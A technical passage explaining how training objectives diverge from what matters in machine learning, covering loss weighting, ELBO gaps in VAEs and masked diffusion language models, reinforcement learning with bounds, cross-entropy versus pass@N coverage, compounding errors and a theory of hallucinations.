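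Loss weights have a large effect in language-model pretraining, in contrast to Byrd and Lipton's results. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on the mathematics loss, with the text unchanged, raised the model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, from 27.7 to 38.6 and its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, from 31.4 to 32.3. Still larger weights improved mathematics further but eventually reduced knowledge scores. The results probably differ from Byrd and Lipton's because a language model does not fit its training text perfectly. Several next words are often plausible, so the loss stays well above zero and the weights continue to matter.

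Weighting can also favour easy examples, the opposite of those active learning selects. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) does this so that a model keeps its earlier abilities. *Data Optimization for LLMs* warns that poorly calibrated weights can emphasise narrow signals and worsen performance elsewhere. One safeguard is to choose the weights by their effect on held-out text from the original distribution, as *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) does for the last phase of pretraining. The weighted training loss may then be a biased estimate of the risk, but an unweighted measure determines the weights.

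Unbiased weighting remains useful for saving computation without changing the objective. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, apply it to reinforcement learning on long answers, where computing an update from every token takes a lot of computation. They cut each answer at a random point and divide each remaining token's contribution by its probability of being kept. On average, this gives the same update as the full answer. Always keeping the first half would be biased, because later tokens, which often contain the final answer, would never count. With an 8-billion-parameter model, random cutting matched training on full answers and reduced the time spent computing updates by 29 percent.

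Cutting answers at random increases variance. If every cutting point in a 1,000-token answer is equally likely, the last token is kept only once in 1,000 times and then has a weight of 1,000. Sang and colleagues recommend choosing the cutting points so that late tokens are not kept too rarely.

The selection probabilities are known in active learning and random cutting, where the algorithm sets them, but not when users decide which outputs to correct. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of output, which contribute 0 and 2 to the training gradient. Users correct 10 percent of the first type and 90 percent of the second, so the average over corrected outputs is 1.8 instead of 1. Weights based on the true rates would restore the average to 1. A developer who cannot tell the types apart sees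 only the overall correction rate of 50 percent, which is accurate but gives every output the same weight and leaves the average at 1.8. Collecting corrections for a random sample of all outputs would reveal the bias and would also cover outputs that users never correct.

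## Maximising a lower bound on likelihood

For many models of images, text and medical data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an example (the model's likelihood). Calculating this probability is impractical because it is a sum with too many terms. Training therefore maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood. The model with the highest bound may not be the one with the highest likelihood.

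### Hidden variables and Jensen's inequality

A latent-variable model explains an observation x by something that nobody observed, z. For a handwritten digit, z might describe the slant and thickness of the strokes. For a patient's blood tests, it might be the rate at which the patient's body absorbs a drug. The model specifies the probability p(z) of each hidden value and the probability p(x|z) of the observation given that value. The likelihood adds up all the possibilities:

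p(x) = Σ p(z)p(x|z).

With 50 hidden binary variables, the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms. If z is continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which rarely has a closed form.

The ELBO turns this sum into an average that a few random draws can estimate. Let q(z) be any distribution over the hidden values that is easy to sample from, and write p(x, z) for p(z)p(x|z). The likelihood is the average of p(x, z)/q(z) over draws of z from q. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

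ln p(x) = ln E[p(x, z)/q(z)] ≥ E[ln p(x, z) − ln q(z)].

The right-hand side is the ELBO.

The size of the gap follows from writing p(x, z) as p(x)p(z|x). Here p(z|x) is the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for z once x is known. Substituting this into the ELBO gives

ln p(x) − ELBO = E[ln q(z) − ln p(z|x)] = KL(q‖p(z|x)).

The gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO is the KL divergence between q and the posterior, which is zero only if the two are equal. The posterior depends on the model's parameters, so the gap changes during training. Training can therefore raise the ELBO while lowering the likelihood, if the gap shrinks by more than the log-likelihood falls.

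### How the bound can rank models wrongly

Suppose a program writes two-word texts and is equally likely to fill in either word first. The order is the hidden variable, and q gives each order probability one half. Two models give the same text the following probabilities.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the first order | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Probability in the second order | 0.10 | 0.24 |
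| Likelihood | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Log-likelihood | −1.39 | −1.43 |
| ELBO | −1.61 | −1.43 |
| Gap | 0.22 | 0 |

Training on the bound would select model B because its bound is higher, even though model A's log-likelihood is 0.04 nats higher.

Choosing a better q would correct the ranking. Under model A, the first order accounts for 0.20 of the total likelihood of 0.25, so its posterior probability is 0.8. If q also assigns it 0.8, A's bound rises to −1.39 and equals its log-likelihood.

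Another option is to keep q and average the ratio p(x, z)/q(z) over K draws of z before taking the logarithm. The expected value of this logarithm is also a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and it approaches the log-likelihood as K grows. For model A, the bound is −1.61 with one draw, −1.50 with two and −1.4265 with five. The last value is just above model B's −1.4271, so the ranking becomes correct.

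### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The decoder turns a hidden vector z into a distribution over observations, and the encoder takes an observation x and outputs a distribution q(z|x), usually a normal distribution with independent coordinates. Training adjusts both networks to increase the ELBO, which in this case equals

E[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)).

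The first term is higher when the decoder can reconstruct x from z. The second penalises differences between the encoder's distribution and p(z), the distribution of z before any observation.

The encoder produces q for a new example in one pass, whereas finding the best q would take a separate optimisation for each example. Using an encoder to avoid these separate optimisations is called amortisation. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) split the gap between the bound and the log-likelihood into two parts. The approximation gap is what remains when q is the best distribution of the permitted shape. The amortisation gap is the additional loss from using the encoder's output instead of that best distribution. They measured both by optimising q separately for each of up to 1,000 training images and estimating the log-likelihood with more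 computationally intensive sampling methods.

| Training images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortisation gap (nats) | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | −89.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 3.06 | 4.22 | −97.5 |
| CIFAR-10, simplified to 3 bits per pixel | 14.75 | 37.47 | −816.9 |

On the two harder datasets, the encoder caused most of the gap. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap to 1.11 nats on MNIST and 3.09 on FashionMNIST.

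Even a large gap causes no objective bias if it is the same for every model. Cremer and colleagues tested whether the bound had shaped the decoder by comparing two MNIST models, one trained with a normal q with independent coordinates and the other with a more flexible q. With the best normal q of the first kind, the bound came within 1.4 nats of the log-likelihood for the first model but fell 24.6 nats short for the second. Training with the simpler q had therefore produced a decoder whose posteriors were much closer to a normal with independent coordinates.

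The flexible q gave a log-likelihood 0.9 nats higher on MNIST, nearly the same on FashionMNIST and 3.7 nats lower on CIFAR-10. A tighter bound removes one source of error, but the resulting model also depends on how well the optimiser trains the more complicated encoder.

A loose bound can even help when data are scarce. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (Shu, Bui and colleagues, 2018) treats the gap as a penalty on the log-likelihood, similar in purpose to the ridge penalty. The gap is large for models whose posteriors the encoder cannot reproduce, so restricting the encoder strengthens the penalty. Shu and colleagues restricted the encoder by adding random noise to its input, which forces it to give similar images similar distributions.

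On three small datasets, the best version of this method raised the log-likelihood of test images by 0.5 nats for MNIST, 1.0 for the handwritten characters in OMNIGLOT and 0.5 for the silhouettes in Caltech 101. Too much noise made the models worse. As with a fixed ridge penalty, the benefit would disappear with unlimited data.

### When training on the bound approaches maximum likelihood

In drug development, statisticians compare models by their likelihood, so an algorithm that maximises only the ELBO is hard to justify. *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (Rohleff and Schropp, 2026) analyses VAEs for models of drug concentration in which each patient has their own absorption and elimination rates. These rates are the hidden variables, and the goal is to estimate how they vary across the population.

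They first prove that, under conditions on the model and on the encoder's training, the usual algorithm converges to points where the slope of the ELBO is zero. At such a point, the log-likelihood has the same slope as the gap, so the point can maximise the likelihood only if the gap is also flat there, as it would be if the normal distributions could match the posteriors exactly.

The corrected algorithm still trains the encoder on the ELBO but updates the population parameters differently. For each patient, it draws K sets of possible rates from a distribution centred on the encoder's output. It gives each draw an importance weight, p(x, z) divided by the draw's probability density, and uses the weighted draws to approximate averages under the true posterior. It then updates the population parameters from those averages.

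Rohleff and Schropp prove that training reduces the magnitude of the log-likelihood's gradient to at most a constant divided by K. Near a well-behaved maximum, the error in the parameters is also at most proportional to 1/K, and it vanishes if K grows during training. The proof assumes that the estimates stay within a bounded region. It doesn't assume that the encoder is well trained, although a poor encoder makes the constant larger. The estimates may converge to a local rather than global maximum.

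The theory was tested on data for the drug theophylline, with ten concentration measurements from each of 12 people. At its exact maximum, the ELBO was only 0.06 nats below the log-likelihood, and the parameter estimates agreed with maximum likelihood to three digits. In a practical run, the encoder's bound was 3.16 nats below the best bound available from normal distributions, about 50 times the gap caused by using normal distributions. With ten draws per person, the corrected algorithm reduced the remaining slope of the log-likelihood from 3.5 to 0.25, but the log-likelihood rose by only 0.14.

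### Masked diffusion language models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text from left to right. The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, which a computer can calculate exactly. A masked diffusion model can generate tokens in any order and several at a time. It starts with a sequence of blanks, predicts the token at every blank, fills in some of them, and repeats until no blanks are left.

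Training hides random tokens in existing text. It draws a number t between 0 and 1, masks each token with probability t, and minimises

E[(1/t) Σ −ln p(xᵢ | visible tokens)],

where the sum runs over the masked positions. For a two-word text, the loss on each word has an average weight of one half when the other word is masked and one half when it is visible. The total is therefore the average of the losses in the two possible orders. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, give a proof for texts of any length: the training loss is the expected negative log-likelihood along a random order, and so it is the negative of an ELBO.

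The hidden variable is the order, as in the example with models A and B. A text of 20 tokens has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, too many to sum their probabilities in practice. The standard model uses a fixed q that gives every order the same probability, so unlike a VAE, it has no encoder that could learn a better q.

The gap is zero if every order gives the text the same probability. This holds for the true distribution of text, since multiplying p(first word) by p(second word | first word) gives the same probability as starting with the second word. So a network that predicted every masked token with the correct probabilities would maximise both the ELBO and the likelihood. If the model class contains such a network, the objective bias is zero, just as it is for a calibrated loss when the class contains every function.

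Real networks make inconsistent predictions. Model A might give the first word a probability of 0.5 and the second word 0.8 given the first, for a product of 0.4. It might also give the second word 0.2 and the first word 0.5 given the second, for a product of 0.1. The two products differ, so these four numbers cannot all come from one joint distribution.

The ELBO also assumes that the model fills in positions at random, but leading open models do not, because random filling produces worse text. Many use a fixed rule, such as filling in the position where the most likely token has the highest probability.

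### Exact likelihood under the sampler in use

A fixed rule makes the likelihood easy to compute. The rule uses the tokens visible so far to choose which positions to fill next, so a given text can arise in only one order. DUEL finds this order by running the generation process with the true tokens in place of sampled ones. The exact likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to these tokens.

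In the two-word example, model A has a likelihood of 0.4 under a rule that always starts with the first word and 0.1 under a rule that always starts with the second. The logarithm of 0.1 is −2.30, which is below the ELBO of −1.61. DUEL is therefore not guaranteed to give a better score than the ELBO, which bounds the likelihood only for random orders, but it consistently did in the tests by Turok and colleagues.

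The largest consequence is a lower estimate of the extra compute needed to train masked diffusion models. Shen Nie and colleagues had estimated that these models need about 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Turok and colleagues rescored the same trained models. At a budget of 10²⁰ operations, the autoregressive loss was 2.436 nats per token, and the masked diffusion loss was 2.897 under the ELBO and 2.825 under DUEL. Using DUEL instead of the ELBO reduced the estimated compute gap from 15.9-fold to 9.4-fold. A difference of 0.07 nats changes the gap this much because doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 4 percent. These DUEL figures are for left-to-right generation and do not directly measure the confidence rule.

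DUEL also changes scores on multiple-choice tests, where the answer with the highest likelihood counts as the model's choice. The table gives the percentage accuracy of LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The tests all have fairly long answers, because order matters little in short ones.

| Test | ELBO | DUEL, most confident position first | DUEL, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
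| LSAT reading comprehension | 55.4 | 60.2 | 65.1 |
| LogiQA | 34.1 | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 41.0 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| PIQA | 74.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| MuTual | 50.1 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| HellaSwag | 70.7 | 71.4 | 71.1 |

The largest gain is 9.7 percentage points, for reading comprehension scored from left to right. With the confidence rule, no gain exceeds 4.9 points.

The ELBO has the same value for every generation rule, so it cannot be used to choose between them. A common alternative is to generate text with each rule and measure how predictable it is to another language model, but that score can improve when the text becomes repetitive. In a comparison of three rules, Turok and colleagues used a language model to judge the quality of the text. DUEL agreed with the judge on all 14 pairs that had a clear winner, whereas the predictability score agreed on eight. With a 110-million-parameter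 model generating several tokens at once, left-to-right generation produced the most repetitive text, which the predictability score ranked best and the judge ranked worst.

DUEL corrects only the measurement of likelihood. The network is still trained on the ELBO, so any bias from that objective remains, and DUEL does not show how good a model trained on the exact likelihood would be. Some newer training methods use masks that resemble those encountered during generation, but their objectives are still bounds. DUEL also does not apply to samplers that choose positions at random or mask tokens again after revealing them. On long texts, it takes more computation than estimating the ELBO, so it suits final evaluation better than monitoring training.

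### Why lowering the bound can raise the likelihood

Pretraining only has to raise the bound, but reinforcement learning also has to make some answers less likely. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the average score. Training raises the log-likelihood of answers that score above average and lowers that of the rest, in proportion to their advantage. Several methods for masked diffusion models replace the log-likelihood with the ELBO.

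Raising a lower bound raises the minimum that the likelihood can take, but lowering the bound does not limit how high the likelihood can be. Training that lowers the bound can therefore appear to suppress a bad answer while making it more common. Suppose a bad answer has the probabilities of model B, 0.24 in both orders. Changing them to those of model A, 0.4 and 0.1, lowers the ELBO from −1.43 to −1.61 but raises the likelihood from 0.24 to 0.25. Changing them to 0.9 and 0.01 lowers the ELBO to −2.36 and almost doubles the likelihood, to 0.455.

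*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Sandwiched Policy Gradient, which raises a lower bound on the likelihood of answers with a positive advantage and lowers an upper bound on the likelihood of those with a negative advantage. Multiplying an upper bound by a negative advantage gives a lower bound on the original term, so the whole objective is a lower bound on the objective computed with exact likelihoods.

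The upper bound belongs to the Rényi family of bounds. In the two-order example, one member of the family is half the logarithm of the average squared probability. It is −1.43 for model B and −1.23 for model A, so lowering it would discourage the change from B to A. The version for masked diffusion models is a sum over tokens plus a constant that does not depend on the weights. Training omits the constant, which does not affect the slope. But the constant grows without limit as the number of generation steps increases, so the full bound is too high to be a useful estimate of the actual likelihood. The method's success therefore depends mostly on whether the slope gives a useful direction for updating the weights.

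Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B on mathematics and logic puzzles. The table shows the full method's gains in percentage points. The first column is the gain over the best earlier reinforcement learning method, for answers of up to 256 tokens. The second is the gain over a version that uses the ELBO for all answers, averaged over three answer lengths.

| Task | Gain over best earlier method | Gain over using the ELBO throughout |
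|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 18.4 | 2.8 |
| Sudoku | 27.0 | 7.6 |

Most of the improvement on the puzzles therefore has other causes, including a change in masking. LLaDA generates answers in blocks from left to right, so the method leaves earlier blocks visible, masks later ones completely and masks random tokens only in the current block. This raised the average Countdown score to 69.9 percent, from 62.8 percent when tokens were masked throughout the answer. The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues used test accuracy to choose both the stage of training to report and a setting of the upper bound.

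The estimate of the upper bound is still biased. The bound's formula takes the logarithm of an average, and training estimates that average from a few randomly masked copies of the answer. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a sample average is too low in expectation, so the estimate can fall below the bound itself. An unbiased but looser bound performed worse. To stabilise training, the full method also averages the upper bound with the ELBO for below-average answers, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. This mixture still scored higher on average than the upper bound alone on all four tasks. On MATH500, the upper bound alone did slightly worse than the ELBO.

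### Training without a likelihood estimate

*GDSD* (Tang, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that Sandwiched Policy Gradient and similar methods suffer from a mismatch between training and generation, in addition to the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood. The sampler generates answers in blocks, filling in the positions where the model is most confident first, but the ELBO describes a model that fills in positions in random order. Policy-gradient methods often correct for differences between the current model and the one that generated the answers by multiplying by a ratio of their likelihoods. If both likelihoods are replaced with ELBOs, the ratio no longer describes the sampler that produced the data.

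Their method, Guided Denoiser Self-Distillation (GDSD), avoids likelihood ratios. It starts from a version of the reinforcement learning problem that penalises the new model for moving far from the old one. The solution has a known form, in which the probability of each answer is multiplied by exp(ψA) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here A is the answer's advantage and ψ sets the strength of the update. GDSD applies the same change to the network's predictions for masked text. Without the rescaling and a second penalty, the loss for an answer x and a masked copy xₜ is

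[ln p_new(x|xₜ) − ln p_old(x|xₜ) − ψA]².

With ψ = 1 and an advantage of −0.5, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability has fallen by about 39 percent. Lowering it further increases the loss, so each update has a definite target for bad answers as well as good ones.

Tang and colleagues compared GDSD with Sandwiched Policy Gradient (SPG) and ESPO, another method based on the ELBO. The table gives LLaDA-8B's accuracy in percent, averaged over three answer lengths. The last column is for a variant that subtracts the average log-probability over the vocabulary, which removes the rescaling constant as the theory requires.

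| Test | SPG | ESPO | GDSD | GDSD, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 82.4 | 86.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| Countdown | 69.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 80.4 |
| GSM8K | 84.2 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| MATH500 | 38.4 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.1 |
| HumanEval-Plus (programming) | 35.0 | 34.6 | 38.6 | 39.2 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.5 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 43.3 |

The gains were larger for Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model. The centred version scored 91.4 percent on Sudoku and 83.5 percent on Countdown, compared with 71.8 and 66.8 percent for ESPO.

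These results show that reinforcement learning can work well without the ELBO, but they do not isolate the harm the ELBO causes, because the methods also differ in other ways and some of the competing scores come from earlier papers. The centred version follows the theory more closely, yet on LLaDA-8B it did worse than the simpler version on three of the six tests.

GDSD also makes approximations. The network predicts masked tokens independently of one another, but the reward depends on the whole answer. If two tokens are masked and an answer is correct only when they match, the target distribution makes matching pairs more likely, and independent predictions cannot reproduce it exactly. Training also masks tokens at random, so the network is still trained on partly filled answers that differ from those the sampler produces.

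## Predicting the next token in place of producing good answers

Predicting the next token of existing text differs from producing good answers in two ways. Existing text contains good and bad answers, and a perfect predictor would reproduce both. The training loss also averages over tokens, whereas users judge whole answers, sometimes after asking for several and keeping the best.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

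Next-token cross-entropy is the average of −ln p(token | earlier tokens) over a body of text. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A cross-entropy of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4, slightly worse than guessing uniformly among seven tokens. Some developers report cross-entropy as "log-perplexity". Lowering the cross-entropy raises the likelihood of the text, which an autoregressive model can compute exactly, without a bound.

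If the model class contains the true distribution of text, minimising cross-entropy on unlimited data returns that distribution. The objective bias is then zero if the loss that matters is log loss on text. But suppose the error rate on some set of problems matters instead, and only one in ten of the solutions to them in the text is correct. The perfect predictor solves these problems one time in ten, so if the class also contains a perfect solver, the objective bias is 90 percentage points.

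A low average loss per token can also hide frequent failures on whole answers. If a model gives each correct token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.99, its cross-entropy is about 0.01 nats per token, but sampling from it produces the complete answer only 37 percent of the time.

### Success in one attempt and in many

When a computer can check answers, as it can by running tests on a program, a developer can sample several answers and keep one that works. Pass@N is the probability that at least one of N independent attempts is correct.

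Suppose each problem has one correct answer. Model A gives it a probability of 0.99 on half of the problems and 0.001 on the other half. Model B gives it a probability of 0.03 on every problem. The average log loss per answer is

A: ½(−ln 0.99) + ½(−ln 0.001) = 3.46

B: −ln 0.03 = 3.51.

Cross-entropy therefore favours A. Whether A is the better model depends on the number of attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Problems A solves | Problems B solves |
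|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 50.5% | 26.3% |
| 100 | 54.8% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 100.0% |

B is ahead from 24 attempts onwards. The average loss does not show this, because A's probabilities near 1 on half of the problems offset its very low probabilities on the rest.

### What coverage measures

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that depends on the number of attempts. Let π(y|x) be the probability of answer y to prompt x in the training text, and π̂(y|x) the model's probability. Their coverage profile is

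Cov_N = P[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where the answer y comes from the text distribution π. Despite its name, it is the share of answers that the model fails to cover, so lower is better. If the text contains only correct answers in the example above, Cov₁₀₀ is 0.5 for A and zero for B.

Coverage determines how well Best-of-N sampling can work. This method draws N answers and returns the one that scores highest on the task. Chen and colleagues show that with at least 2M ln(1/ε) attempts, a model's success rate is at most Cov_M + ε below that of the policy it is compared with, provided Cov_M is at most one half. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this takes 922 attempts. Conversely, every model has some task on which N attempts fall short of the comparison policy by at least half of Cov_{2N}. This is a worst case, since a model that fails to cover one derivation may still reach the right result by another.

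The training text must contain good answers. If 10 percent of its answers are right and the model fails to cover a share ε of the text at level N/10, the error on the task can be as large as 10ε.

### From cross-entropy to coverage

A low cross-entropy does guarantee some coverage, because the model's excess log loss per answer is the KL divergence from the text to the model. If the model fails to cover a share c of answers at level N, those answers contribute at least c ln N to the divergence. The remaining answers can contribute a negative amount, but never less than −c. Hence, for N above e,

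Cov_N ≤ KL/(ln N − 1).

At N = 1,000 the bound is 0.59 for both A and B, though the true values are 0.5 for A and zero for B. The bound is much worse for long answers, because the divergence of a whole answer usually grows with its length. An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Guaranteeing that the model covers 90 percent of answers would then take about 7 × 10⁴³ attempts (ln N = 101).

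Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is very large. If a coin lands heads once in 1,000 throws on average, a sample of 100 throws contains no heads about 90 percent of the time, and maximum likelihood then gives heads a probability of zero. The divergence is infinite, but the model fails to cover only heads, which occurs in 0.1 percent of throws.

Chen and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the class contains the true distribution, the maximum-likelihood model trained on n answers satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors,

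Cov_N ≤ (1/ln N) × min over ε of [ln 𝒩(ε)/n + ε] + [ln 𝒩(c ln N) + ln(1/δ)]/n.

Here c is a small constant, and the covering number 𝒩(α) is the smallest number of distributions needed to approximate every model in the class to within α in log-probability on every answer. The first part shrinks as the number of attempts grows. The second part accounts for rare answers, like the heads in the example, and requires only a very coarse approximation of the class. Answer length does not appear in the formula, although it can affect the covering numbers. For a finite class of M models, both covering numbers are at most M, and the failure rate is of order ln(M/δ)/n whatever the answer length.

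The proof uses the fact that each training answer a model fails to cover at N = 100 lowers its log-likelihood by at least 4.6 nats (ln 100) relative to the true distribution. The model can be the maximum-likelihood solution only if it makes up this deficit on other answers. But because a model's probabilities sum to one, the chance that a fixed model's log-likelihood on the sample exceeds that of the true distribution by more than t is at most e⁻ᵗ. An answer that falls short by 1,000 nats counts as one coverage failure, the same as one that falls short by 5, so coverage can converge while the average loss stays high.

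### Experiments with paths through graphs

Chen and colleagues tested the theory with small transformers that had to find a path through a layered graph. Some nodes were dead ends, and where several valid paths existed, a hidden rule usually determined which one the training data used.

In the first experiment, 90 percent of the graphs followed one rule and 10 percent the opposite rule, and the model could not learn to tell the two kinds apart. During fine-tuning the KL divergence fell steadily, but coverage first improved and then got worse. The best checkpoint for repeated sampling came midway through fine-tuning, when the model handled both kinds about equally well.

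A simplified calculation shows why. A model that cannot tell the two kinds apart minimises cross-entropy by giving the common rule's path a probability of 0.9 and the other path 0.1. Its KL divergence is 0.33 nats, against 0.69 for a model that gives each path 0.5. With one attempt, it finds the right path 82 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the evenly split model. With five attempts, the evenly split model does better, finding the right path 96.9 percent of the time against 94.1 percent.

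The second experiment varied the number of layers in the graphs from 8 to 24. About 5 percent of the graphs followed a rule too hard to learn from the available data, with a choice between two nodes in half of the layers. If a model guesses at every choice, these graphs add 0.14 nats to the divergence with 8 layers and 0.42 with 24. At N = 16, it fails to cover the same 5 percent in both cases. Measurements at the end of training showed this pattern, with divergence growing in proportion to path length while coverage did not change.

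These are small synthetic tasks built to expose the effect. They show that cross-entropy and coverage can diverge, but not how often this happens in large models trained on ordinary text.

### Training and selecting for many attempts

The theorem applies to the exact maximum-likelihood model, which nobody computes for a large network. For a simplified linear language model, Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce a model with poor coverage on long answers. On some prompts the gradients grow with answer length, which forces a low learning rate and makes learning on other prompts very slow. Dividing each batch's gradient by its norm removes the dependence on length. They suggest that the popular optimiser Adam may have a similar advantage, but do not prove it.

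They analyse two other changes to training and generation. In one, the model takes a small gradient step on each token it generates and resets its weights after the answer. The other applies when a student model learns from a teacher with known probabilities, and ignores the rest of an answer once the student's accumulated divergence from the teacher exceeds ln N.

The most practical remedy is a tournament between saved checkpoints. For each checkpoint and rival, a developer measures the share of held-out answers to which the rival gives at least N times the checkpoint's probability. The developer then picks the checkpoint whose largest share against any rival is lowest. In the graph experiment, this method selected better checkpoints for pass@N than choosing the lowest KL divergence did. The tournament does need strong rivals. With N = 100, a tournament between A and B alone is a tie, because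 neither ever gives the right answer 100 times the other's probability. Adding a third model that gives every right answer a probability of 0.5 would reveal A's weakness on half of the problems.

Another approach is to change the loss itself. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that cross-entropy makes models overconfident, which limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Its modified loss is the negative logarithm of the chance of success within N attempts:

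−ln[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ],

where p is the model's probability for the correct answer. At N = 100, the average of this loss is 1.18 for model A and 0.05 for model B, so the ranking is reversed. The slope equals that of cross-entropy multiplied by

Np(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹/[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ].

The factor is 0.95 at p = 0.001, 0.15 at p = 0.03 and nearly zero at p = 0.99. Training therefore stops raising probabilities that are already high enough and concentrates on the problems the model would still miss. The loss improved results on the MATH benchmark and on MiniF2F, a set of theorems to prove by computer. It suits only tasks where someone can recognise a correct answer among many, so model A is still better for a chatbot that replies once.

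### Whether small errors compound

A well-known objection to next-token prediction is that small errors add up. If each step of an answer has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that 100 steps contain no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. For 1,000 steps it is 0.004 percent.

The theory behind the objection comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell considered a learner that errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach. After its first error, it may face situations that never occurred in training and err at every remaining step. Over T steps, the expected number of errors can be of order εT² instead of εT. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, that is up to 1 error per run instead of 0.01.

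The same gap exists in language models. Developers train them by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where its own predictions were wrong. When it generates an answer, it continues from its own output.

The 37 percent figure assumes that no error can be repaired. If a model corrects nine in ten of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1 percent per step and the figure rises to 90 percent. The calculation also takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenge this assumption in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showing that training with the log loss on complete sequences can directly control the error of the whole sequence, regardless of its length.

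Suppose the expert always gives the same answer to a given prompt, and the class contains M deterministic models, one of which copies the expert perfectly. A model that deviates anywhere in its answer on more than a share ε of prompts matches all n training answers with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model that matches all the training answers deviates on less than a share ln(M/δ)/n of prompts. For a million models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.17 percent. That averages to about 0.0017 percent per step for answers of 100 steps, and a tenth of that for answers of 1,000 steps. The error rate per step falls with length because longer answers contain more information about the expert.

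The result assumes that the steps share parameters, as they do in a transformer, and that the class contains the expert. With separate parameters for each step, ln M would grow in proportion to length and the advantage would disappear. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop the second assumption and find that the error of next-token prediction, relative to the best model in the class, can then grow with length. Compounding is thus a real risk for a model too limited to represent the text, and no class of practical networks contains the true distribution of human writing. But a fixed error rate per step still predicts poorly how such a model will do on long answers.

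### A failure of teacher forcing during training

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict well. This problem is separate from compounding error, in which a model predicts well in training but its errors accumulate when it generates text.

Their example is a graph with several arms leading out from a centre. The model sees the list of connections in random order, along with the centre and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal. The first step is hard because the model must work out which arm leads to the goal. Under teacher forcing, every later step is easy because the model sees the correct previous node and only has to look up its neighbour. Once it learns this shortcut, which happens quickly, the later tokens provide no signal that would teach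 it to plan, and it ends up guessing the first step.

On a graph with five arms of five nodes each, such a model predicts 84 percent of tokens correctly and has a cross-entropy of 0.32 nats per token, but it finds the right path only 20 percent of the time. Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, both failed this way on test graphs drawn from the training distribution.

Reversing the answer solves the problem, since only one path leads from the goal back to the centre. Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training, so that the model must predict the whole path at once, also worked on some of the graphs. The networks can therefore learn the task, and the failure comes from how they were trained. However, the example is artificial, and ordinary text often contains intermediate reasoning that makes the first step of an answer easier to learn.

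### Confident errors

Language models often state false facts confidently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that cross-entropy training produces these errors even when the training text contains none. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of recognising one.

Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of errors. In the recognition task, half of the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can serve as a classifier by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If this classifier is wrong at a rate c, the share of errors in the text the model generates is at least

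2c − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their probability in the text. Whenever δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by a common factor and rescaling would lower the cross-entropy, so a model at the minimum has δ = 0. If nothing in the training data distinguishes true statements of some kind from false ones, both c and the error rate are high.

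No pattern connects people's names with their birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They expect this because the share of facts seen once is an estimate of the chance that the next fact is one the model has never seen.

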